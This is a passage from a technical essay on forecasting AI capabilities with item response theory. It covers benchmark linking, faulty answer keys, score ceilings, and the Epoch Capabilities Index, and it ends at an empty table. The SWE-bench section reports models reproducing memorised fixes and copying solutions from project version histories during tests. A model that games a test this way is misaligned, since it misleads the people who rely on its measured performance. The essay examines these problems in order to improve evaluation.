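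More discriminating items do not solve this. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1−p), so doubling its discrimination a from 1 to 2 quadruples the information when its difficulty equals the AI model's ability. But if its difficulty is four units below that ability, the same change cuts the information from 0.018 to 0.0013. Zhou and colleagues fitted 11 benchmarks and found that the difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0.

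In adaptive testing, testers give the model the item that is most informative at its current estimated ability, update the estimate, and repeat until the standard error is small enough. Truong and colleagues tried this on 200 simulated test-takers and reached the same reliability as random selection with 53 percent fewer questions on average. On AIR-Bench, a suite about AI safety, 31 questions were enough when the procedure could choose from a bank of 5,236. It fell short with a much smaller bank, which had too few questions of the right difficulty. Adaptive testing makes a suite cheaper to run, but it can't measure models whose ability is beyond the hardest items.

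Choosing a fixed subset of informative items can also sharpen comparisons. Zhou and colleagues selected 1,000 of 41,871 items by how informative they were, then compared the resulting ranking of strong models with one based on human preferences. The rank correlation was 0.90, against 0.24 with all the items. This evidence is limited because the same models' results helped determine which items counted as informative. The sample also seems small, since the correlations are consistent with a comparison of only seven models, with one pair in the wrong order using the subset and eight using all the items.

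### Linking an old suite to a new one

IRT is most useful to forecasters when a suite saturates and testers replace it with a harder one. Linking puts both suites on one scale through the models or items they share. Suppose suites A and B each have 100 items, all items within a suite are equally difficult, and testers ran models 2 and 3 on both suites.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Ability | Ability if the link is 0.5 too low |
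|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | not run | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | not run | 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | not run | 73% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | not run | 88% | 5 | 4.5 |

If the difficulty of suite A is fixed at 0, a model's ability equals its log-odds on A. Model 2 has an ability of 1 and log-odds of about −2 on suite B, so the difficulty of B is 3. Model 3 has an ability of 2 and log-odds of about −1 on B, which also gives 3. The later models' abilities are therefore their log-odds on B plus 3. On A they would have scored about 95, 98 and 99 percent, which are too close together to separate reliably with 100 items.

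Suppose the two shared models had scored 18 and 38 percent on B through luck. The same calculation puts the difficulty of B at 2.5, and every model tested only on B comes out 0.5 too low, as in the last column. A straight line through all six models has a slope of 0.87 per release instead of 1, and it reaches an ability of 10 about 1.4 releases late. Adding later models moves the slope back toward 1, but each new point is still 0.5 too low. Testing the later models on more items does not remove this error, because it comes from the link.

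In this example, chance alone gives the link a standard error of 0.27, so an error of 0.5 would be unlikely but not extraordinary. Each further change of suite adds another link. If the links' errors are independent, the standard error grows to 0.38 after two links and 0.60 after five. Running more of the old models on the new suite would reduce the error, and it takes little effort compared with the harm a misleading forecast could do.

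Real links also contain systematic errors. Takayama and Shimizu combined two collections of results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard supplied the probability that each model gave to the correct option, while Stanford's HELM project recorded only whether the model's answer was right. The collections shared the questions and 22 models, but ability estimates for the same models tended to be higher with the HELM data. Much of the gap seemed to disappear when the researchers counted the leaderboard's most probable option as the model's answer, but the remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects. If testers switch scoring methods partway through a trend, the change can look like progress.

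### Do the assumptions hold for AI models?

These calculations assume that one ability explains all the results, that results on different items are independent once ability is known, and that an item's parameters are the same for every model. Reliable estimates of the item parameters also require many different test-takers.

A single ability per model is a surprisingly good rough description of the results. Truong and colleagues collected results for 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, hid a fifth of the results, and predicted them with the Rasch model. The predicted chance of passing was higher for a hidden pass than for a hidden failure 83 percent of the time. Giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset raised this only to 87 percent. However, much of the accuracy came from estimating which questions were hard, so this is weaker evidence for a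 single ability than it seems.

The fit also varies greatly by subject. Takayama and Shimizu found that a single pattern accounted for 64 percent of the variation in MMLU results for high school psychology, but 26 percent for abstract algebra and 21 percent for high school mathematics. Many of these models may have been guessing on the mathematics questions, which would also produce a weak common pattern.

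Items often come in families, such as questions about the same text or tasks that use the same software. A model that misunderstands the text or can't operate the software will fail several items for the same reason. In *BRIDGE*, each machine-learning competition counts as three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median, and winning a medal. These outcomes aren't independent, because winning a medal nearly guarantees the other two. If 100 items form 20 families of five, and items within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for ability, they provide only about as much information as 33 independent items. The true standard error is then 1.7 times the reported one.

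Difficulty can also change when items leak into training data. If 10 of suite B's 100 items leak, a model that would have scored 50 percent scores 55, and its estimated ability rises by 0.2 with no improvement in skill. Later models are more likely to have seen the items, so leaks tend to make a trend steeper. Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high guessing parameters as a possible sign of contamination, although clues in the wording of multiple-choice options could also raise them. Item difficulty may also depend on the prompt and the software around the model, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* cautions that difficulties estimated in one set-up may not apply in another.

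The shortage of test-takers is harder to fix. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations show that errors in item parameters shrink with the square root of the number of AI models, so more questions do not make up for too few models. Asking the same model again reduces noise but does not add a test-taker. Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted no better than the Rasch model, probably because even 172 AI models were too few to estimate the extra parameters. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters per item from just 12 AI models. Their estimates were fairly stable when they refitted random subsets of the items, but every refit used the same 12 AI models.

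*Item Response Scaling Laws* partly solves this problem by recording the probability that a model gives to the correct answer instead of a pass or failure. In its simulations, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover the Rasch difficulties, while pass-or-fail data required at least 64 test-takers. But the simulated probabilities differed from the true ones by only about 0.01, which made the difficulties easy to recover.

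Large collections of models contain fewer distinct test-takers than their size suggests, because many of the models are related. The 6,612 test-takers in *Item Response Scaling Laws* are snapshots of models trained on 25 mixtures of data. In Takayama and Shimizu's collection, models derived from the open model Mistral formed a separate band on a plot of ability against average score, which suggests that related models share particular strengths and weaknesses. The usual standard errors are too small because they are calculated as if each model were an independent test-taker. The estimated difficulties may also reflect what is hard for one family of models, which is a problem if the next leading model comes from another family.

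### Have these methods predicted stronger models?

Most item-level studies of language models have aimed to reproduce a known score with less testing. Maia Polo and colleagues set this pattern in 2024 with *tinyBenchmarks*, which estimated MMLU scores from about 100 questions. Truong and colleagues went further and trained a predictor to estimate a question's difficulty from its text, which worked about as well as estimating it from models' answers. This could help with items that no model has attempted, but the predictor was trained on how difficult questions were for existing models.

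They also fitted ability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, using 67 models. For models and questions left out of the fit, the predictions ranked a pass above a failure 82 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but they held out a fifth of the models without separating older from newer ones, so the result does not test how well the method forecasts the next generation.

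*Item Response Scaling Laws* comes closer by using small models to predict larger ones. For 20 mixtures of training data, the researchers fitted ability trends to smaller models and used them to predict which mixtures would give the best benchmark scores at one billion parameters, using only 50 questions per benchmark. Their method matched the best conventional one on three benchmarks and beat it on four, but found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In another test, abilities estimated from easy questions alone predicted how scores on harder ones would rise. Both results support a common scale, but the item difficulties came from models trained on five other mixtures, apparently including models of the target size. A forecaster would have no comparable models with which to calibrate the items for a new frontier model. One billion parameters is also tiny by current standards.

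Only *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) separated the data by date. It used 574 runs of a commercial data-analysis agent on a suite of 519 questions, estimating the item parameters from the first 28 days and testing them on the next 24. With 200 adaptively chosen questions, the Rasch model estimated the full pass rate with an average error of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.79 for random selection. A version of the model with several abilities per run reduced the error to 1.03. The item difficulties therefore remained useful for later versions of the same agent, at least for a few weeks. But each estimate used the later version's answers to 200 questions, so it measured that version's performance rather than forecasting it.

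None of these studies ran the test a forecaster would most want, which is to fix the item difficulties using one generation of frontier models, extend the ability trend, and check the predicted pass rates against a stronger generation.

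## Label errors and scores that cannot reach 100 percent

A perfect model would still lose a point on any item whose answer key is wrong. If 5 percent of a suite's items have wrong keys, the suite's ceiling, or highest possible pass rate, is 95 percent. The log-odds of a raw pass rate don't account for this ceiling, because the formula sets the maximum at 100 percent. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that errors in a benchmark could make scores level off below 100 percent, but their fitted curves still run from 0 to 100 percent.

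### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

Answer keys sometimes contradict the task instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ScienceAgentBench, a suite of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The instructions for one task ask for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script checks for drug names, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

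Programming suites usually grade answers with hidden tests, which can reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests check for fixes to three bugs.

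Models fail some items for reasons unrelated to the question. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on Epoch AI's systems, for example when their tests need internet access. If those tasks were kept and every model failed them, the highest possible score would be 96.8 percent.

Other faults raise scores. Weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, and a model that saw the answers in training can pass items it could not otherwise solve. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these fixes. Maintainers may reject working code for its style, though, so the rejection rate only partly measures how lenient the tests are.

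A simple model of a whole suite includes both kinds of fault:

observed pass rate = floor + (ceiling − floor)·σ(a(θ − b))

The floor is the pass rate that a model with no relevant ability would get from lucky guesses and lenient tests. The σ term is the model's true success rate on items that work properly, and it equals (observed − floor)/(ceiling − floor). The earlier correction for guessing is the same formula with a ceiling of 100 percent.

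### Steady progress under a ceiling of 95 percent

Suppose four successive models have true success rates of 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75 percent, so each makes half as many mistakes as the one before. The suite has a floor of zero and a ceiling of 95 percent.

| Model | True success | True log-odds (gain) | Recorded score | Log-odds of recorded score (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 85.5% | 1.77 |
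| 2 | 95% | 2.94 (+0.75) | 90.3% | 2.23 (+0.45) |
| 3 | 97.5% | 3.66 (+0.72) | 92.6% | 2.53 (+0.31) |
| 4 | 98.75% | 4.37 (+0.71) | 93.8% | 2.72 (+0.19) |

Progress is almost perfectly steady, but in the recorded scores it appears to slow to a quarter of its true pace. The recorded log-odds of later models cannot exceed 2.94, however good those models become.

Correcting for the ceiling solves this problem only if the forecaster knows where the ceiling is. The next table shows the true log-odds estimated from the same four scores under several assumed ceilings. The last column extends each model series at its average gain until it reaches 99.9 percent true success.

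| Assumed ceiling | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Releases after model 4 until 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.77 | 2.23 | 2.53 | 2.72 | 13.3 |
| 96% | 2.10 | 2.75 | 3.31 | 3.76 | 5.7 |
| 95% (correct) | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.66 | 4.37 | 3.5 |
| 94% | 2.31 | 3.18 | 4.21 | 6.22 | 0.5 |
| 93% | 2.43 | 3.49 | 5.51 | none | none |

Guessing the ceiling one point too low makes steady progress look as if it is accelerating sharply, because estimated ability rises towards infinity as a score approaches the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 93 percent, model 4 has no ability estimate, because its score implies a true success rate above 100 percent. Guessing the ceiling one point too high makes steady progress look as if it is slowing, but the error is smaller.

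### Why the scores do not reveal the ceiling

Four scores on one suite cannot determine four abilities and a ceiling, because there are five unknowns. Any ceiling above 93.8 percent fits the scores exactly, but each implies a different set of abilities. A forecaster could choose a ceiling by assuming that ability rises steadily.

A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the recorded scores, with no ceiling, comes within 0.8 percentage points of all four scores. On a suite of 500 items, each of these gaps is smaller than one standard error, so the fit looks fine. But the line rises by only 0.31 per release, less than half the true pace.

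Results for individual items are more useful. On 500 items, model 4 would fail about 31, of which 25 are faulty and six are genuine misses. Repeated attempts rule out most random slips, leaving items that are either faulty or too hard for the model. Comparing several strong models narrows the search further, because an item that any model passes legitimately cannot be impossible, and items they all fail are good candidates for inspection.

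But reviewers still have to read the remaining items and tell the faulty ones from the hard ones. If they wrongly classify three of model 4's six genuine misses as faulty items, its estimated log-odds rise by 0.69, about as much as the true gain from one model to the next. Checking a random sample is much too imprecise at this level. If reviewers find five faults in 100 randomly chosen items, the estimated ceiling is 95 percent with a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than the range from 94 to 96 in the table.

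### What audits have found

Northcutt and colleagues in 2021, and later the re-annotated benchmark MMLU-Redux, showed that label errors were widespread in well-known question sets, as Tu and colleagues recount. Error rates have often turned out to be higher than first estimated. When Epoch AI had a random subsample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42 percent. Across all four tiers, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

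Some of the corrections behind the 42 percent may not have changed the expected answer, so the highest possible score may have been above 58 percent. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right as written, a perfect model would have scored about 67 percent. A recorded score of 50 percent would then mean a true success rate of 75 percent, with log-odds of 1.1 instead of zero.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with the 138 tasks that its older o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. The tests required unstated implementation details in 35.5 percent and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8 percent, and 5.1 percent had other problems.

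The audited tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4 percent is weak evidence about the other 362. The audit does show that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The other tasks are clearly possible to pass, because o3 solved them consistently, but some may have lenient tests or leaked answers, which an audit of failures would miss.

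After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder suite with 731 public tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the suite. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the suite is broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would add to these counts.

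Experts who re-reviewed 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics suite, revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them, even though the benchmark had already gone through independent review. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues used language models to check instructions, reference solutions, grading scripts and software environments against one another. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed.

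*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An AI auditor found major faults in 25.7 percent of the tasks, ranging from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in safety and alignment. These rates are rough. On three suites with known faults, between 41 and 58 percent of the auditor's findings exactly matched a listed fault. Some of the rest were real but unlisted faults, and others were surely false alarms. The auditor also missed between 17 and 38 percent of the listed faults.

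None of these audits gives a separate error rate for cybersecurity suites, which would help in forecasting a cyber threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that every item can be passed, but the grading may still be lenient.

Even a good audit leaves some faulty items in place, which keeps the highest achievable score below 100 percent. If 50 of 500 items are faulty and reviewers remove 40 of them, ten faulty items remain among 460, and the highest achievable score rises from 90 to only 97.8 percent. Cleaned subsets are still very useful because testers can rescore old models on them. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks they had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a suite of command-line tasks, and some models changed places in the rankings.

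Rescoring requires knowing which tasks are faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its two audits without labels for each task. He wants every leaderboard to include its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. The software vendor Morph reports that Scale, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, released a validated set of 642 tasks in September 2026. A forecaster would need to link scores on the new set to the old scores before treating them as one trend.

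### Scores above the valid share

In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. That is a gain of only 0.35 in log-odds, which looks like a slowdown. But if the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score was 83.6 percent, and the log-odds gain measured against that maximum was 1.25, which is rapid progress.

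On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed 17 results above that 83.6 percent ceiling, led by Claude Opus 5 with 97.0 percent, or 485 of 500 tasks. Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible, because there are only 418 other tasks.

Leaked answers are one likely explanation, because a model that has memorized the original fix can use function names that the description leaves out. OpenAI saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version in which the parameter had appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three reproduced parts of the original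 fixes or descriptions.

Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

But a model can score above the valid share without a leak. A stronger model may infer the expected names from conventions in the surrounding code, and the reviewers may have marked some merely difficult tasks as impossible. OpenAI cites a top score of 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, well above the 70 percent of tasks that it considers sound, but some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and these do not lower the ceiling. Weak tests were the fault that engineers chose most often for 9.4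 percent of the suite, and the figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1 percent. Excluding those tasks puts the ceiling at about 75 to 77 percent, so the top score still exceeds it, but by much less.

A score below the share of valid tasks doesn't rule out leaks either. The best result in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* is 61.5 percent, which a model could reach by remembering some answers and failing many valid tasks. Forecasters therefore need direct evidence of leaks, such as a comparison between old items and new ones of similar difficulty. Developers already have some evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged signs of memorisation in notes to their published coding scores, as Ganhotra points out.

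### Refusals

Refusals create a score ceiling that comes from the model rather than the suite. If a model declines to attempt 10 percent of the items in a cyber suite and testers count the refusals as failures, the model cannot score above 90 percent.

Suppose an older model refuses 2 percent of the items and passes 90 percent of the rest, while its successor refuses 10 percent and passes 97.5 percent of the rest. The recorded score falls from 88.2 to 87.8 percent, even though the log-odds of passing an attempted item rise by 1.5. Auditing the suite for faulty items would not uncover this, because the items have no errors.

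Testers can report refusals separately or run a version of the model without its safeguards. Leaving out the refused items is riskier, because a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. Refusals are part of the result if the threshold concerns what an ordinary user can get the model to do. But if it concerns what the model could do once someone had bypassed its safeguards, counting refusals as failures underestimates the danger.

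### Dropping the items that every model fails

Many of the items that no model has passed will be faulty, but deleting them all would also remove sound items that are too hard for current models. Suppose a suite has 100 items, of which five are faulty and ten are sound but very hard. The best current model passes the other 85, and its successor also passes eight of the hard ones. If the 15 unpassed items had been deleted before the successor was tested, both models would score 100 percent and the suite would not show the improvement.

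| Items kept | Current model | Successor | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 85.0% | 93.0% | 0.85 |
| The 95 sound items | 89.5% | 97.9% | 1.70 |
| The 85 that the current model passes | 100% | 100% | undefined |

Keeping the faulty items hides half of the progress, which is still better than dropping all 15 unsolved items and hiding all of it. Removing items is much safer when reviewers have found a specific fault in each one.

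Auditors should inspect the items that models pass as well as those they fail. An audit that looks only at failures removes faults that lower scores but leaves those that raise them. It can also favour the model whose failures determined which items to check. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it audited because o3 struggled with them, so removing the faulty ones would tend to raise o3's score more than that of an equally good model that failed on different tasks.

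## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Removing faulty items raises a suite's ceiling, but strong models soon reach the new one. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so any longer trend has to pass from one benchmark to the next. Ho and colleagues built such a trend by linking whole benchmarks. Their data contain one overall score for each pair of model and benchmark, instead of a pass or failure on each item, and their formula has the same form as the two-parameter model:

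score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Difficulty and slope now describe a whole benchmark instead of a single item.

### The original fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores, because most models were never tested on most of the benchmarks. The gaps are acceptable if many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the researchers left out any model with fewer than four scores. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent set-up. The other results came from outside sources, which often used different supporting software for different models. Some scores are not pass rates. For example, one creative-writing benchmark reports average marks, and DeepResearch Bench reports citation accuracy. The fit treats all the scores as fractions between 0 and 1.

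The researchers then used least squares, choosing the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty for large values. Fixing the zero point and the unit leaves 253 numbers to estimate, which takes a few seconds. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute figures, so it does not force newer or larger models to rank higher. It assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification.

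On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A straight line fitted to the models that set a record on release rises by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, or little more than four months of progress at that rate.

### From index points to scores

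The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks and links to the public code. The index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale, GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the second. Growth of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 or 16 index points a year, depending on which version is set to 130.

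The formula can convert an index value back into expected benchmark scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI puts the difficulty of both at 145.4. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's, and the last two apply the same formula to stronger models.

| Ability (index points) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
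|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 176 | 92% | 99.8% |

WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but raising the pass rate from 20 to 80 percent requires a gain of 35 points on the ability scale for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, those gains take two and a half years and eleven months, respectively.

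### How the scale outlasts its benchmarks

A gain from 166 to 176 raises the expected score by eight points on WeirdML but by only one on ARC-AGI, which is too little to notice. Epoch AI doesn't have to delete a saturated benchmark like ARC-AGI, because it still helps place older models and hardly affects the estimates for new ones, which depend on harder benchmarks.

The handover relies on models that score in the usable range on both an old benchmark and a new one. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini has an index value of 142. It scored 78 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19 percent on FrontierMath. Models like this determine the distance between the two benchmarks, as models 2 and 3 did for suites A and B in the earlier example.

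Epoch AI's index includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule excludes models tested only on benchmarks where they pass or fail almost everything. It also means the index can't rate a new model until testers have run it on four benchmarks hard enough for it. The scale has no maximum, but the supply of hard benchmarks limits how high it can measure.

### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

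Suppose the best models have an ability of 150, rising by 14 points a year, and score 5 percent on a new benchmark. If the benchmark's slope is 0.21, its difficulty is 164, and the best score would reach 50 percent after one year. If the slope is 0.08, the difficulty is 187, and reaching 50 percent would take 2.6 years.

Scores of 2, 3 and 5 percent all lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where small errors can hide the slope that a wider spread of scores would reveal. If the fitted slope is too shallow, the estimated difficulty is too high. Ho and colleagues attribute the overestimated difficulty of their newest benchmarks to this flat region, and their error bars for those benchmarks are much wider. A forecaster who took the estimates at face value would expect these benchmarks to take longer to saturate than they do.

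The first high score on a new benchmark is also hard to interpret, because the model may be exceptional or the benchmark may be easier than it seemed. The model's estimated ability can therefore shift as other models are tested on the same benchmark.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian fit in 2026. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The old method produced one best value for each ability, difficulty and slope. The new one draws thousands of complete sets of values, and sets that fit the scores well appear more often. A model's index value is its average over these draws, and its 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

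The Bayesian version is better for comparing two models. Each draw contains an ability for every model, so the share of draws in which one model has the higher ability estimates the probability that it is better. The error bars in the original paper marked how far an ability could move before the fit became 5 percent worse, which does not correspond to any particular probability.

The new fit also makes different assumptions about noise. It assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

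2s√(p(1−p))

Here p is the expected score and s is the noise at an expected score of 50 percent, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. If s is 10 percentage points, the noise is 6 points at an expected score of 90 percent and 2 points at 99 percent. The fit therefore gives less weight to scores on noisy benchmarks, whereas the original fit treated all errors of the same size equally.

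High scores have more influence in the Bayesian fit because the expected noise is smaller near the top. In the original fit, predicting 98 percent for a model that scored 100 counted no more than predicting 48 percent for a score of 50. In the Bayesian fit, the expected noise at 98 percent is only 2.8 points, so the same two-point error counts much more. Epoch AI clips perfect scores to 0.999 because a beta distribution can't produce exactly 1, and the choice of that limit also affects the fit.

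Tim H (2026) objected to the new version on this ground in November, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The table shows how the sensitivity arises in a simplified case where a model has a perfect score on one benchmark, s is 10 percentage points, and the benchmark's slope and difficulty are known. It gives the ability that best fits that one score, in index points above the benchmark's difficulty.

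| Value that replaces 100% | With ARC-AGI's slope (0.21) | With WeirdML's slope (0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 21 | 55 |
| 0.9999 | 23 | 61 |

Changing the limit from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds about two points with the steep slope and six with the shallow one, or two to five months of progress at the frontier. In the real index, a model's other scores hold its estimate down, so the effect should be smaller. The limit affects the strongest models most, because they have the largest number of perfect scores.

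Some of Epoch AI's other choices suit forecasting well. The prior for ability is flat over a very wide range, so it doesn't pull estimates for the best models towards the average, as a bell-shaped prior would. The prior for slopes assumes that benchmarks have similar slopes, and the fit estimates how similar from the data. This should help with new benchmarks, because when their scores give little information about the slope, the estimate depends more on the typical slope of the other benchmarks.

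### Why two models have no error bars

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty on the index, even though their benchmark scores are as noisy as those of other models. Epoch AI fits the data on a raw scale, then stretches and shifts each draw so that these two models land on exactly 130 and 150. Three invented draws show how this affects the other models.

| Draw | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | GPT-5, raw | New model, raw | New model, index |
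|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 160 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 165 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 157 |

In the first draw, the new model is 1.5 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is, so its index value is 130 + 1.5 × 20 = 160. Its raw ability is the same in all three draws, but its index value varies by eight points because the gap between the two fixed models varies. Because those two models' index values are fixed, the uncertainty about their abilities appears in the other models' intervals instead.

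This matters more as the frontier moves away from GPT-5. If the true raw gap between the fixed models is 10 percent smaller than the estimate, a model at 166 should be at 170, and growth of 14 points a year should be 15.6. Comparing growth rates between two periods is safer, because an error in the unit multiplies both rates by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### Which benchmarks count, and how much

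In the original fit, a score on a benchmark with 50 items counts as much as a score on one with 14,000. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on benchmark B and 40 percent on benchmark C, and both have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The best fit predicts the average, 55 percent, which corresponds to an ability of 0.20. If B's owners publish it as two halves and the model scores 70 percent on each, the average of the three scores is 60 percent and the ability rises to 0.41. That increase is equivalent to more than four months of progress, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

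With dozens of benchmarks, splitting one in two would have much less effect, but the Bayesian version would still treat the halves as separate evidence. Several benchmarks that test nearly the same skill can have an effect similar to a split. Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions instead, but these aren't available for many benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also checked how much the growth rate depends on their choice of benchmarks. They repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.43 to 0.64, so the trend does not seem to depend on a few influential benchmarks. But random removal can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. They think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they note that benchmarks are often unrealistic.

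The choice of starting date makes a bigger difference. The main estimate uses data from 2023 onwards. When the researchers added about 100 earlier scores, the estimate fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The early data are sparse, and part of the drop may reflect a real change of pace, since Epoch AI reports that progress accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. Still, extending the slower line for three years gives a forecast about 0.4 units lower, or roughly nine months of progress at the faster rate.

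### Benchmarks that developers optimise for

Developers may train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would raise their index values without a matching gain in general ability. To look for this, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately from nine benchmarks that major AI developers had publicly reported and from ten that they had not, then compared the estimates. All 19 benchmarks dated from 2024 or later, which kept the two groups similar in difficulty. The researchers repeated the comparison using different benchmarks to fix the scale.

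Abilities were 0.12 units higher on average with the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random many times and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so random divisions often produced gaps at least as large.

This is only weak evidence that optimisation isn't a problem. Judging by the p-values, the test could only have detected a gap of around 0.2 units or more, so it could easily have missed three months of inflated progress. Reporting a score is also a poor sign of optimisation, because a developer can report a benchmark without training for it, or train for one that it never reports. For the growth rate, the main concern is optimisation that gets stronger over time, because a constant boost to every model would leave the slope unchanged.

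Developers may also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI takes some results from their reports, and limits the bias this could cause by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

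### The latest frontier values

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier of the index has risen roughly linearly, at 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. The table gives Epoch AI's values for some leading models.

| Model | Release | Index value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
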